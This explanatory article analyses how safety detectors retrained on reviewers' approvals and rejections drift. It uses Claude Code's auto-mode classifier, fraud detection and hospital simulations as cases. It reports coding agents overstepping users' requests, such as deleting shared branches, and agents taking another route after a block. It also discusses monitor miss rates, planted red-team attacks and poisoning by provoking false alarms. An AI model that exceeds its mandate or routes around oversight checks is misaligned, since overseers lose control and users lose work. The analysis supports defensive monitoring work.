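# Safety detectors retrained on human approvals and rejections, and how they drift

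## How approvals and rejections retrain a safety detector

A safety detector is a classifier or a set of rules that flags inputs or actions as possibly harmful. Examples include spam filters and systems that raise alarms on a company's network, pick out posts for a moderator, or stop an AI agent before it deletes something. With most detectors, a person reviews some of the flagged items and decides whether each was really harmful. In many systems, this verdict then changes the detector by becoming a training example, a new cut-off, or an instruction to stop flagging similar items. The changed detector then selects what the person reviews next. This feedback loop is an ordinary way to keep a detector useful, but it can also make the detector worse, gradually and without anyone intending it, because the people giving verdicts mostly see only what the detector selects.

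AI coding agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files on a programmer's computer, show the loop at a small scale. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users to approve commands and file changes one by one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most subscription plans have started in "auto mode" since August 2026, where a classifier checks the riskier actions and blocks any that look dangerous.

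### One action, once round the loop

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal log of incidents. A programmer asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent lists the branches on the shared server, builds a pattern that matches some of them, and issues a command to delete them. The request is vague, the programmer may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and the deletion is irreversible.

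Many actions never reach the detector. Claude Code skips the check for file reads, searches, edits inside the project folder, and most actions that the user's own settings already allow. A command that deletes branches on a server isn't exempt by default, so it goes to the detector.

Most detectors then compute a score that rises with the estimated danger, and flag the item if the score passes a threshold. Claude Code's classifier is a language model that produces no score. It first answers yes or no to whether to block, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is yes, the model makes a second pass, in which it reasons before deciding. The wording of the instruction, rather than a threshold, makes the first pass strict and the second more lenient.

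A flagged item becomes an alert when it reaches a person, which under manual approval happens at every prompt. In auto mode, the agent first receives the block with a reason and looks for a safer approach. The system alerts a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a user can also open a list of recent denials and mark one for another try.

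Approving an item labels it safe, and rejecting it confirms that it is harmful. Suppose the programmer checks, finds that the branches were dead, and approves the deletion. They can also add a rule that allows commands of this form from now on. If they do, the next matching deletion runs without a check, and nobody approves or rejects it.

"Approval," "rejection" and "positive" can mean opposite things in different fields. A network analyst who closes an alert as a false positive has approved the underlying event, though in everyday speech they have rejected the alert. Much of the theory of feedback loops draws its examples from lending and hiring, where the "positive" decision is the approval. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that a lender learns about repayment only from people who got the loan. For a detector,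 "positive" always means flagged as harmful, and only flagged items get labels, so the operator learns nothing about the actions the detector let through.

A verdict is also only somebody's judgement. In the coding example, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably for routine, safe commands, so we can't tell from this figure alone how many people were reading them.

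### What the counts measure

A few ratios recur in writing on detectors, and one table of invented counts can define them. In this example, a coding agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of which are truly harmful.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are truly harmful, 100 / 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the detector flags, 80 / 100, or 80%. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the remaining 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags, 198 / 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, 80 / 278, or about 29%. Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both involve the 198 false alarms. Those false alarms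 are only 2% of the harmless items but about 71% of the flagged items, so a detector with a low false positive rate can still be wrong in most of its alerts.

Reviewers see only the 278 flagged actions. If their verdicts are right, they can calculate precision exactly. They can also estimate the false positive rate well, because harm is so rare that almost all unflagged actions are harmless. They can't determine recall, because the 20 misses are among the 9,722 actions that nobody reviewed. A detector that missed 200 would produce the same alerts and receive the same verdicts. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

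To estimate recall, someone has to find harmful items another way. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, taken from sessions where an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The classifier's first pass missed 6.6% of them and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary traffic, measured on 10,000 real actions. Adding the second pass cut the false positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The 17% is uncertain because it represents only about nine actions and the test set could not include oversteps that no employee noticed.

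### The forms an update can take

The most thorough update changes the detector's weights, the numbers inside a trained model that determine its output. Verdicts accumulate as labelled examples, and training adjusts the weights so that the output agrees better with the labels. The computation can be quick. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system for sorting security alerts that retrains in about 26 minutes. Gathering enough verdicts and testing the result generally takes longer. An operator who kept the old weights can restore them quickly, but that also discards what the model learned from correct verdicts. Removing one mistaken verdict means training again without it, because its influence has spread through the whole model. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues) calls this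 property of machine learning "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

Moving the threshold is much simpler. It means changing one number, which takes effect at once. The operator can reverse it just as fast, though that doesn't undo any harmful actions missed in the meantime. The drawback is harder to notice. Suppose reviewers in the example complain about false alarms, and the operator raises the threshold, which cuts false alarms from 198 to 99 but also cuts the harmful actions caught from 80 to 65. Precision rises from 29% to about 40%, which pleases the reviewers, but misses rise from 20 to 35, and no verdict records the increase. Thresholds also go stale when the weights change, as Sculley and colleagues warn, since a score of 0.7 from the new model may not mean what it meant from the old one.

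An exclusion stops a detector from flagging a given circumstance, and a standing permission in an agent's settings does the same thing. When Claude Code asks whether it may run a project's tests, the user can answer yes for this one time, or yes and "don't ask again" for commands that begin the same way. According to Anthropic's documentation, the second answer is saved in a settings file that covers every future session in that repository (the project's store of code). Approvals to edit files lapse when the session ends. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also saves allowed commands to a rules file, and OpenAI notes that the agent may itself propose the rule. In security operations, a preview feature of Microsoft's Sentinel monitoring service helped analysts turn their verdicts into exclusions. It looked for users, machines or addresses that kept appearing in incidents analysts had closed as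 false positives, and an analyst could exclude each one by clicking a plus sign beside it.

Exclusions act quickly. In Claude Code, adding or removing a rule takes effect from the agent's next action. Deleting one line undoes an exclusion, which in principle makes it the easiest kind of update to reverse. But someone has to remember that the line exists, and a working exclusion produces no alerts to remind them.

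A rule stored in memory is a plain-language sentence that the detector takes into account when judging a command, so its reach depends on interpretation. An exclusion, by contrast, matches the text of a command and skips the detector. Claude Code's classifier works from stored sentences, such as a description of which servers and storage belong to the user's company. If the user has written no such description, the program offers after several blocks to draft one from the project's files and the commands of recent sessions. The user accepts or discards the draft as a whole, and a reset command later removes all the user's own entries at once. Other systems derive the rules directly from users' verdicts. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) leaves the underlying detector fixed and turns users' corrections into written policies. Hedwig, a system by Shukla and colleagues summarised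 in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), learns guidelines from developers' decisions about when a coding agent should stop and ask. A stored rule is easy to delete, but it may be hard to work out which rule caused a bad decision when several bear on the same case.

The last form feeds past verdicts to the detector as inputs and leaves its weights, threshold and rules unchanged. Turcotte and colleagues do this with the share of similar alerts that analysts escalated over the past 1, 7 and 30 days, refreshed within five minutes. A mistaken verdict therefore skews the inputs within minutes, then drops out automatically after 30 days. The model in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) applies the same idea to permissions, predicting whether a user would let an agent have a piece of data. Its predictions were correct 66.9% of the time with no history of that user, and one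 to four past decisions improved that by 10.8%. "Correct" here means agreeing with the user, so a model that perfectly predicted a careless user's decisions would repeat that user's mistakes.

These updates also differ in whether anyone tests them before they take effect. A programmer's "don't ask again" changes the system without a test, but Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested an update to Anthropic's classifier in 2026. Apollo first planted synthetic attacks in recorded coding sessions and passed the successful ones to Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Anthropic reports that the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both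 sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Developers can also leave the detector as it is and change what reaches it. When too many mundane actions need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide to the automatic reviewer in Codex, recommends widening the safe area in which the agent works freely rather than teaching the reviewer to approve noisy requests forever. But this is done partly through narrow standing permissions, so it moves the problem of exclusions more than it removes it.

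### Drift from outside and drift from the loop

Freezing the detector keeps bad verdicts out, but it isn't safer for long, because attackers change their methods. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested a fixed detector of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a language model out of its safety training) and found that the share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months of 2023 data. Legitimate users also change what they do. And a detector that ships to everybody starts out wrong about each place it is used. By default, Claude Code's classifier treats only the current project and its configured servers as trusted, so it may block a programmer from sending code to their own employer.

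Drift is a change over time in a detector's error rates. A new kind of attack raises the miss rate, and a new but harmless habit, such as a team's move to a different storage service, raises the false positive rate. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call such outside changes exogenous, and call changes that follow from decisions based on the model endogenous. Endogenous changes can occur with a coding agent. For example, a user allows a script because it is harmless, and months later the agent runs the same script with a destructive option that the allow rule also covers. Or the classifier blocks one route and the agent takes another, so the classifier now receives different actions from those it was tuned on.

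Pagan and colleagues classify feedback loops by the part of the system that the decision feeds back into. The loop runs through the model when verdicts on flagged items become the training set, and through the features when past verdicts serve as inputs. They add that there is no loop through the model if examples enter the training data regardless of what the detector decided. Labels for a random sample of unflagged items would partly meet this condition.

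*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) observes that both kinds of drift can be present together. They can look identical to a reviewer, but outside drift is a reason to update more often, while drift from the loop may get worse with every update. A rough way to tell them apart is to keep a frozen copy of the original detector and run both versions on the same fresh, independently labelled items. If both have declined, the items have changed. If only the updated version has declined, the updates are the cause. The comparison is rough because the loop can also change the items, as when a blocked agent finds another route.

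Four pressures push the loop towards bad updates:

- Truly harmful items are rare, so even a good detector raises mostly false alarms, and the verdicts contain few examples of the thing it exists to catch.
- Reviewers who face a long run of false alarms give each new one less care, a decline known as alert fatigue.
- Some reviewers, or automatic rules acting for them, give the usual verdict without examining the item at all, which is rubber-stamping.
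- An adversary can provoke false alarms on purpose, so that people approve or exclude the very pattern that a later attack will use; this is one form of poisoning, the deliberate feeding of a learning system with data or verdicts that worsen its later decisions.

The evidence on these pressures comes mostly from separate fields: security operations, spam filtering, content moderation, clinical prediction and, more recently, the permissions of AI agents. Combining the findings into one account of how the loop degrades takes some inference. For example, a programmer whose own work is held up by a permission prompt may behave quite differently from a network analyst reviewing somebody else's alerts at the end of a shift.

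## What base rates do to alerts and to the labels reviewers return

Rare threats lead to mostly false alarms. The usual example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. In a city of a million, 100 people have the disease, and the test finds 99 of them. It also gives a positive result to 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess a much higher number because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy.

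The general formula comes from the same counting. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Of N items, bN are harmful, and the detector flags rbN of them. The other (1 − b)N are harmless, and it flags f(1 − b)N of those. Dividing rbN by the total flagged gives precision, and N cancels:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule, which here turns the probability of a flag given harm (recall) into the probability of harm given a flag (precision). It's often easier to work with the odds, meaning the number of true alerts for each false one:

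true alerts / false alerts = b/(1 − b) × r/f

Improving the detector changes only r/f, the ratio of recall to the false positive rate. Recall can't exceed 100%, so a detector that already catches half of all harm can at most double the odds that an alert is real by catching more. The gain from lowering the false positive rate has no such limit, and cutting the rate tenfold improves the odds tenfold. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate has to be roughly as low as the base rate.

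### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied this reasoning to systems that search network logs for intrusions. Axelsson imagined a site with a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. The site's computers write a million log records a day. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million.

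If the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of its alarms are real. With a more realistic recall of 70%, 58% are real. If the false positive rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect recall. If each group of ten records counts as one event, this last detector raises about 100 false alarms a day and two real ones.

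One officer could perhaps get through a hundred alarms, but Axelsson worried that so many false ones would teach the officer to ignore them all. In the longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson acknowledged that nobody had tested this in intrusion detection and relied instead on research in power stations, paper mills and ships. That research suggested that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

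The journal version also compares the target false positive rate of one in 100,000 with published test results. Several detectors had rates ten to a thousand times too high, including all the statistical ones that flagged unusual user behaviour. A few others came close, though Axelsson doubted how well those results would hold on working networks.

Axelsson guessed the base rate and treated all intrusions as one kind of event. What gets counted also matters. An intruder who uses a stolen account for weeks leaves traces in far more than ten records, which raises the base rate per record and gives the detector many chances to catch the intrusion. But the basic constraint still holds, and Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, call it a primary driver of alert fatigue. They cite one large operation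 where real attacks accounted for about 0.01% of daily alerts.

Axelsson also calculated the probability that an item without an alarm is harmless, and found it so close to 100% that it gave "no cause for concern". That is true of any single item, but the probability is almost useless for judging the detector, because at Axelsson's base rate a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.998%.

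### Anthropic's classifier at an assumed base rate

The precision of Claude Code's classifier depends both on how often the agent attempts something dangerous and on the classifier's error rates, which Anthropic published in March 2026 (0.4% false positives and 17% misses). The table applies the published error rates, for the quick first pass alone and for the full system, to an assumed base rate of 10 dangerous actions in 10,000.

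| | False alerts | True alerts | Dangerous actions missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 849 | 9.3 | 0.7 | 1% |
| Both passes | 40 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 17% |

Both passes receive the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. In this example, the second pass re-examines the roughly 860 actions flagged by the first and removes more than 800 false alerts, but misses one more dangerous action. Anthropic found a similar trade-off on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, where adding the second pass raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%.

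In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Sometimes it treated an earlier approval of a similar action as consent. So a past approval can weaken this detector within a session, without retraining.

Better recall hardly changes precision. In a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands (937 of 1,053). At that recall, if the false positive rate stayed at 0.4%, precision at the assumed base rate would rise only from 17% to 18%. The base rate matters much more. With the March figures, precision is 68% if one action in 100 is dangerous and 2% if one in 10,000 is. The error rates also depend on the kind of work. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions on deliberately ambiguous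 tasks, partly because many were file edits that never reach the classifier.

Low precision also makes counts of blocked actions hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, have included a block since mid-May, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is effective. That may be true, but false alarms alone could produce the same percentage. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block.

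A false alarm in auto mode usually does little harm, because the agent tries another approach. Low precision matters more when people review the alerts and their verdicts become labels.

### From alerts to labels

Suppose human reviewers check every action this classifier flags and reject 13.6% of the dangerous ones and 3% of the harmless ones. Both figures come from Anthropic but were measured in other settings. The 13.6% comes from paid testers who each saw one planted command, and the 3% comes from ordinary users' responses to all permission prompts, including dangerous ones. This example scales up to a million actions, 1,000 of them dangerous, so that the label counts are whole numbers.

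| Verdict | Truly dangerous | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected, so labelled "harmful" | 113 | 120 | 233 |
| Approved, so labelled "safe" | 717 | 3,876 | 4,593 |
| All flagged actions | 830 | 3,996 | 4,826 |

Only about half of the "harmful" labels are right (113 of 233), and about 16% of the "safe" labels are wrong (717 of 4,593). A flagged action has a 17% chance of being dangerous before review and a 16% chance after a reviewer approves it, so these reviewers' approvals, which make up 95% of the labels, provide almost no information.

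The verdicts also make the detector look less precise than it is. An operator who treated them as correct would calculate a precision of 233 / 4,826, or about 5%, when the true figure is 17%. The operator might well raise the threshold in response.

Changing the base rate moves the two kinds of label error in opposite directions:

| Dangerous actions | "Harmful" labels that are right | "Safe" labels that are wrong |
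|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 65% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 48% | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 2% |

When threats are very rare, most of the actions a model is trained to treat as harmful are harmless ones that reviewers rejected. When threats are more common, the rejections are mostly right, but many of the approved actions are dangerous. More careful reviewers improve the approvals a great deal and the rejections less. If reviewers caught 90% of dangerous actions and still rejected 3% of harmless ones, only 38% of the "harmful" labels would be right at a base rate of one dangerous action in 10,000. The reviewer is a second detector with the same problem Axelsson described, a false positive rate that is too high for the base rate.

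The borrowed figures may not hold for flagged actions. Harmless actions that a classifier flags probably look more suspicious than the average prompt, so reviewers may reject more than 3% of them, which would make the "harmful" labels less accurate. Reviewers may also reject far more than 13.6% of the dangerous ones. In one experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants asked about individual actions approved 40% of those that overstepped the user's request, and so rejected 60%. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, replacing 13.6% with 60% makes 81% of the "harmful" labels right and 8% of the "safe" labels wrong, so the labels are still contaminated, but much less than with the borrowed figure.

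### Labels that never arrive, or arrive late

The arithmetic so far covers only flagged items. Fraud detection is a good example of what happens to the rest, because banks eventually learn about some of the fraud they missed. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) studies European card payments from late 2013, with about 160,000 transactions a day, about 304 of them fraudulent. It assumes that investigators can check 100 alerts a day, so a classifier picks the 100 riskiest transactions and investigators phone the cardholders to find out whether each was genuine.

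Investigators therefore label about 0.06% of the day's transactions. Even if every alert were correct, they would leave two thirds of the frauds unlabelled. With the best design in the study, about 70 of the 100 daily alerts were real frauds. Fixing the number of alerts makes this precision far higher than in Axelsson's example, but it also lowers recall, which works out at roughly 23%.

The other transactions enter the training set as genuine by default if the cardholder doesn't dispute them within a certain time. Nearly all these labels are correct, since only about 0.2% of transactions are fraudulent. But the wrong ones are frauds that both the detector and the cardholder missed, so the next version learns to treat those patterns as normal. The operator of a coding agent may not have even an equivalent of cardholder disputes, because nobody receives a monthly statement of the agent's actions.

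Labels also arrive late. According to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), an alert may wait from a few minutes to several days for an investigator, and the default labels take longer, perhaps a month. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues compared a classifier trained on labels at least a week old with an idealised one that had correct labels for every transaction of the past week. Both learned from about the same number of days, but the idealised one gave more precise alerts because fraud had changed enough in a week for the delay to matter.

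An operator thus has a few recent labels from a skewed selection and many older ones that cover all cases. The 2015 study found that pooling them worked poorly, probably because the old labels swamped the new. Training one classifier on each kind and averaging their scores raised precision from 56% to 70% on the 2013 data, and from 56% to 66% on data from 2014.

This shows that investigators' verdicts are valuable even though they come from a skewed sample, but they aren't enough by themselves. In the 2017 study, the classifier trained only on verdicts was the worst of those tested at ranking the full set of transactions. It had learned to separate frauds from payments that resemble frauds, and had seen few ordinary payments.

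Statisticians often correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to the kinds of example it underrepresents. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried this on investigators' verdicts, and the alerts became less precise. Investigators are more likely to check transactions that look risky, so the correction gives the least weight to the transactions most likely to be fraud. The same method worked when the researchers drew a random sample from payments above €500, where selection didn't depend on suspicion of fraud. Weighting also can't make up for a kind of fraud that never appears among the alerts.

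### Checking what the detector let through

The direct remedy is to review a random sample of everything, flagged or not. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues thought this was impractical because investigators would ignore requests to check payments that were probably genuine. The 2013 data support their view, since 100 random checks a day would find one fraud about every five days.

Even with such a sample, the operator has to assume some limit on how fast error rates change, because labels take time to arrive. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves this with two imaginary worlds in which the operator has identical records of transactions, scores and past labels. Every current automatic decision is right in one world and wrong in the other, so the operator can't tell them apart from the records alone. Deng's procedure makes the assumed limit explicit by adding an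 allowance, which grows with the average age of the labels, to the error rate estimated from random audits. The system may act alone only if the total stays below a set maximum.

The audits take up reviewers' time. Deng simulated them on three sets of financial data, assuming no change over time. On one set the system could handle 84% of cases automatically, but random audits of those cases raised the review workload from 16% to 24%. Too many audits used up the time automation was meant to save, but automation was delayed when there were too few.

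Audits for rarer harms need better reviewers as well as more of them. In the coding example with one dangerous action in 1,000, the classifier lets through about 1.7 dangerous actions in every 10,000, so an auditor would have to read nearly 5,900 unflagged actions to come across one. Reviewers with the borrowed rates would probably approve it, and would reject about 176 of the harmless ones. Only about one in 1,300 of their rejections would be correct, so an estimate of recall based on their verdicts would be worthless.

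### What the arithmetic leaves open

All these calculations treat reviewers' error rates as fixed, but those rates probably depend on the alerts. If false alarms make reviewers less careful, lower precision also reduces the share of dangerous actions they reject, and the labels get worse than the tables suggest. The tables also assume that each action is either dangerous or not. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports that reviewers of 125 coding-agent actions agreed only moderately about which were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the "wrong" labels in any real system will therefore be honest disagreements, and we can't use Bayes' rule to work out how many.

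How much wrong labels change the detector also depends on how they are used, not just on how many there are. The 717 dangerous approvals in the example may have little effect if they join a large training set of carefully checked cases, but they could matter a lot if the model trains mainly on recent verdicts. If each approval creates an exclusion, a single mistaken approval lets through every later action of that form.

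A cautious designer might require three approvals before creating an exclusion. At the borrowed rate, a dangerous kind of action that comes up three times would still get all three approvals 64% of the time if the verdicts were independent. The real figure could be higher, because the verdicts probably aren't independent: someone who approved a command yesterday is likely to approve it again today.

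## Simulations of models retrained on labels they influenced

To measure whether a detector gets worse each time it is retrained on wrong labels, an operator needs correct labels for comparison, which the retraining loop rarely supplies. Researchers have therefore simulated the loop. They take old records with known outcomes, corrupt some of the labels in the way a deployed model might, retrain the model, and repeat. The most detailed simulations use hospital data, where the wrong labels make a model flag too much. If a safety detector's reviewers usually approve, the same process makes the detector flag too little.

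### A prediction of death that comes true

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) starts with a hypothetical patient in intensive care. A model wrongly predicts that the patient will die. The doctor trusts the prediction and switches from treatment to palliative care, and the patient dies. The hospital's records now contain a death that matches the prediction, and the next version of the model trains on it.

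Only false alarms corrupt the records in this way. If the model wrongly predicts that a dying patient will live, the patient gets treatment and dies anyway, so the label is correct.

The researchers simulated the loop using MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019. They selected 31,269 stays of at least 48 hours, each described by 47 features such as heart rate and blood glucose. About 10% of the patients died.

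The main experiment used logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted measurements and converts the total into a probability. The researchers shuffled the records, trained the first version on 10% of them, and fed in another 70% in batches as if they were new patients. The last 20% served as a test set with correct labels throughout. At the start, the model wrongly flagged 20% of the patients who survived. Each round had four steps:

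1. The current model predicts death or survival for every patient in the new batch.
2. For each survivor the model wrongly flagged, the simulation changes the label to "died" with probability γ, the trust level. All other patients keep their correct labels.
3. The model trains on the resulting labels.
4. The simulation resets the threshold so that the false positive rate again appears to be 20%, judging by the original records and the new ones together.

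In the simulation with γ = 1, which assumes doctors adopt every wrong prediction of death, the false positive rate on the test set kept rising as the updates continued. The researchers describe this growth as uncontrolled.

Rough arithmetic shows why. Of 1,000 new patients, 100 die and 900 survive. The model wrongly flags 180 of the survivors, and with full trust all 180 are recorded as deaths. Nearly two thirds of the recorded deaths (180 of 280) are then false. Resetting the threshold to keep the apparent false positive rate at 20% doesn't fix this, because that rate now means flagging 144 of the 720 patients still recorded as survivors. If the updated model also flags the 180 mislabelled survivors, as its training encourages, the true rate is 324 out of 900, or 36%. The original records, which are correctly labelled, hold the rate down somewhat. The false positive rate rose even faster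 when the researchers left the threshold unchanged.

### Why the AUC stayed flat

Researchers often judge such models by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

In the logistic regression experiment, false positives rose while the AUC stayed about level. Retraining raised the scores of many survivors, so more of them crossed the threshold, but it left the order of the scores roughly unchanged, and the AUC depends only on that order. A different threshold would still have restored the original 20% false positive rate, but finding it requires correct labels.

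With other models, the damage did show in the AUC. Adam and colleagues also ran the loop year by year with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Retraining each year on correct labels gave the best AUC, a version never updated after 1997 did clearly worse, and retraining on the corrupted labels did worst. Updating is normally good practice because patients and treatments change over two decades, but here the hospital would have done better to keep the old model.

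A real hospital would also have to calculate the AUC from the corrupted labels, which make the model look better than it is. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), by the same group, points out that performance can then seem stable, or even seem to improve, while the model gets worse. Hospitals often test a new model silently before adopting it, comparing its predictions with outcomes but not showing the predictions to doctors. A silent trial can't reveal the feedback loop, because predictions hidden from doctors don't change outcomes.

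A model can cause this kind of harm without being retrained. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) analyses a single deployment with no update and identifies the conditions under which a model harms patients even though its measured performance does not decline.

### What speeds the loop up or slows it down

The update method makes a large difference to how fast false positives rise. In the 2020 simulation, they rose fastest when each update adjusted the weights once, using only the newest batch. Refitting the model on only the past year's data was also among the worst methods. An earlier study had recommended that method for this hospital's data because it adapted quickly when the hospital changed its record system in 2008. False positives rose most slowly with methods that kept the original records and every later batch.

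A formula in the 2022 paper explains the benefit of keeping old data. In simplified form, suppose a share q of each new batch has wrong labels, and the operator has n₀ clean original records and n new ones. The wrong share of the whole training set is then

q × n / (n₀ + n)

The wrong share is half of q when there are as many new records as old, and two thirds of q when there are twice as many. If the operator discards old data as new data arrives, the clean records eventually disappear and the wrong share reaches q. This matches the experiments in the 2022 paper, where frequent small updates did no more damage than a few large ones when data accumulated, but much more when a sliding window dropped old records.

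False positives also rose much more slowly when simulated doctors adopted the model's wrong predictions only 50% to 90% of the time and otherwise relied on their own judgement. The doctors' own false positive rate, varied from 1% to 20%, had little effect on the result.

The researchers also made trust depend on performance by setting it to one minus the model's most recent false positive rate. This slowed the loop for XGBoost, another model made of decision trees, but failed for the random forest. The simulated doctors judged the model by its performance on the original training records. The random forest's threshold rose quickly during the updates, which reduced its false alarms on those old records, so trust went up while performance on new patients got worse. A real operator who keeps testing a detector on the same old examples could also come to trust it more as it gets worse.

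The 2022 paper moved to neural networks and added two datasets, one on income and one on credit risk. It mostly assumed that every wrong prediction becomes a wrong label, but one experiment compared two ways of halving the wrong labels. In one, the model kept its 20% false positive rate and the simulation corrected half of the wrong labels at random. In the other, a higher threshold cut the false positive rate to 10% and every remaining error became a wrong label. The two started with about the same number of wrong labels, but random correction preserved performance considerably better. Raising the threshold removes only the borderline errors, while random correction also catches some of the confident ones. This suggests that careful review of some alerts can protect a model better than raising fewer alerts, though real reviewers don't correct labels at random.

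On the hospital data, the threshold with the best initial F1 score (a single number that combines precision and recall) gave a false positive rate of 19%. A threshold with a slightly lower F1 reduced that rate to 9%, and this more cautious model performed better on average in the years after 2002.

Larger networks were more fragile when the initial false positive rate was higher. Size made no clear difference at 10%, but at 20% a network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression. The network was the better model when the labels were clean, but it had enough capacity to memorise wrong labels. Standard techniques that discourage memorising, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training, slowed the decline substantially.

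### Finding and removing the wrong labels

Adam and colleagues proposed a statistical test for the feedback loop in 2020. When wrong predictions of death turn into recorded deaths, the model seems to catch a larger share of all deaths than it did before deployment, and the test checks whether the increase is too large to be chance. The test needed between 20 and 440 new patients to detect the loop. With 1,000 original training records, the false positive rate had barely changed by then, but with only 100, one model's rate had risen from 5% to 25% after 40 patients.

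This test needs an outcome for every patient, flagged or not. A hospital has these outcomes because it records all deaths, but the operator of a safety detector usually has labels only for flagged items.

The researchers compared three ways of removing suspect records before each update:

- Discarding every new patient whom the model had flagged came closest to an ideal method that removed exactly the wrong labels.
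- Discarding a random selection of recorded deaths, enough to bring the death rate back to its expected level, worked nearly as well.
- Discarding the flagged patients with the least confident predictions did worst, though it sounds the most precise.

The crudest method, discarding flagged patients, may have succeeded partly because of this dataset, since it improved the AUC even when there was no feedback loop. It also transfers badly to safety detectors, where the flagged items are often the only ones anyone has reviewed. Discarding them would leave a training set of unflagged items assumed to be safe.

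In 2022, the group tested more elaborate methods, which estimate how much each training example helps or hurts the model. On the income data, these methods found randomly placed wrong labels fairly well but did poorly at finding those the loop had produced. On the credit data, no method found the loop's errors better than chance. These errors are hard to spot because they follow the model's own pattern. The group suggests asking doctors for their opinion on a random fraction of patients before they see the model's prediction, and excluding cases where its predictions appear unreliable.

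The researchers call the 2020 study a worst-case analysis, and its starting false positive rate of 20% is high. On simple artificial data, the model got worse and then recovered as correct labels accumulated. But other simulations also found harm from retraining, including one based on 130,000 critical care admissions that ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises. After one retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of harmless cases that a model correctly leaves unflagged. One model's influence can also spoil the training data of another. A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital had already been using one for kidney injury.

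### Where an endless loop ends up

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, ask what happens if a loop runs forever. They track the distribution of a model's prediction errors. Let f_t(x) be the density of errors of size x after t steps. One step of predicting, mixing the predictions into the data and retraining turns it into the next distribution:

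f_{t+1} = D_t(f_t)

Here D_t stands for everything that happens in the step. The main theorem applies when f_t(x) always stays below a curve of the form ψ_t × |g(ψ_t x)|, where g is a fixed function with a finite total area and ψ_t is a positive number that can change over time. Increasing ψ_t makes the curve taller and narrower around zero. The errors shrink to zero if ψ_t grows without limit, and spread out without limit if it falls to zero. In the simplest version of the model, the distribution stays the same if ψ_t settles at a constant.

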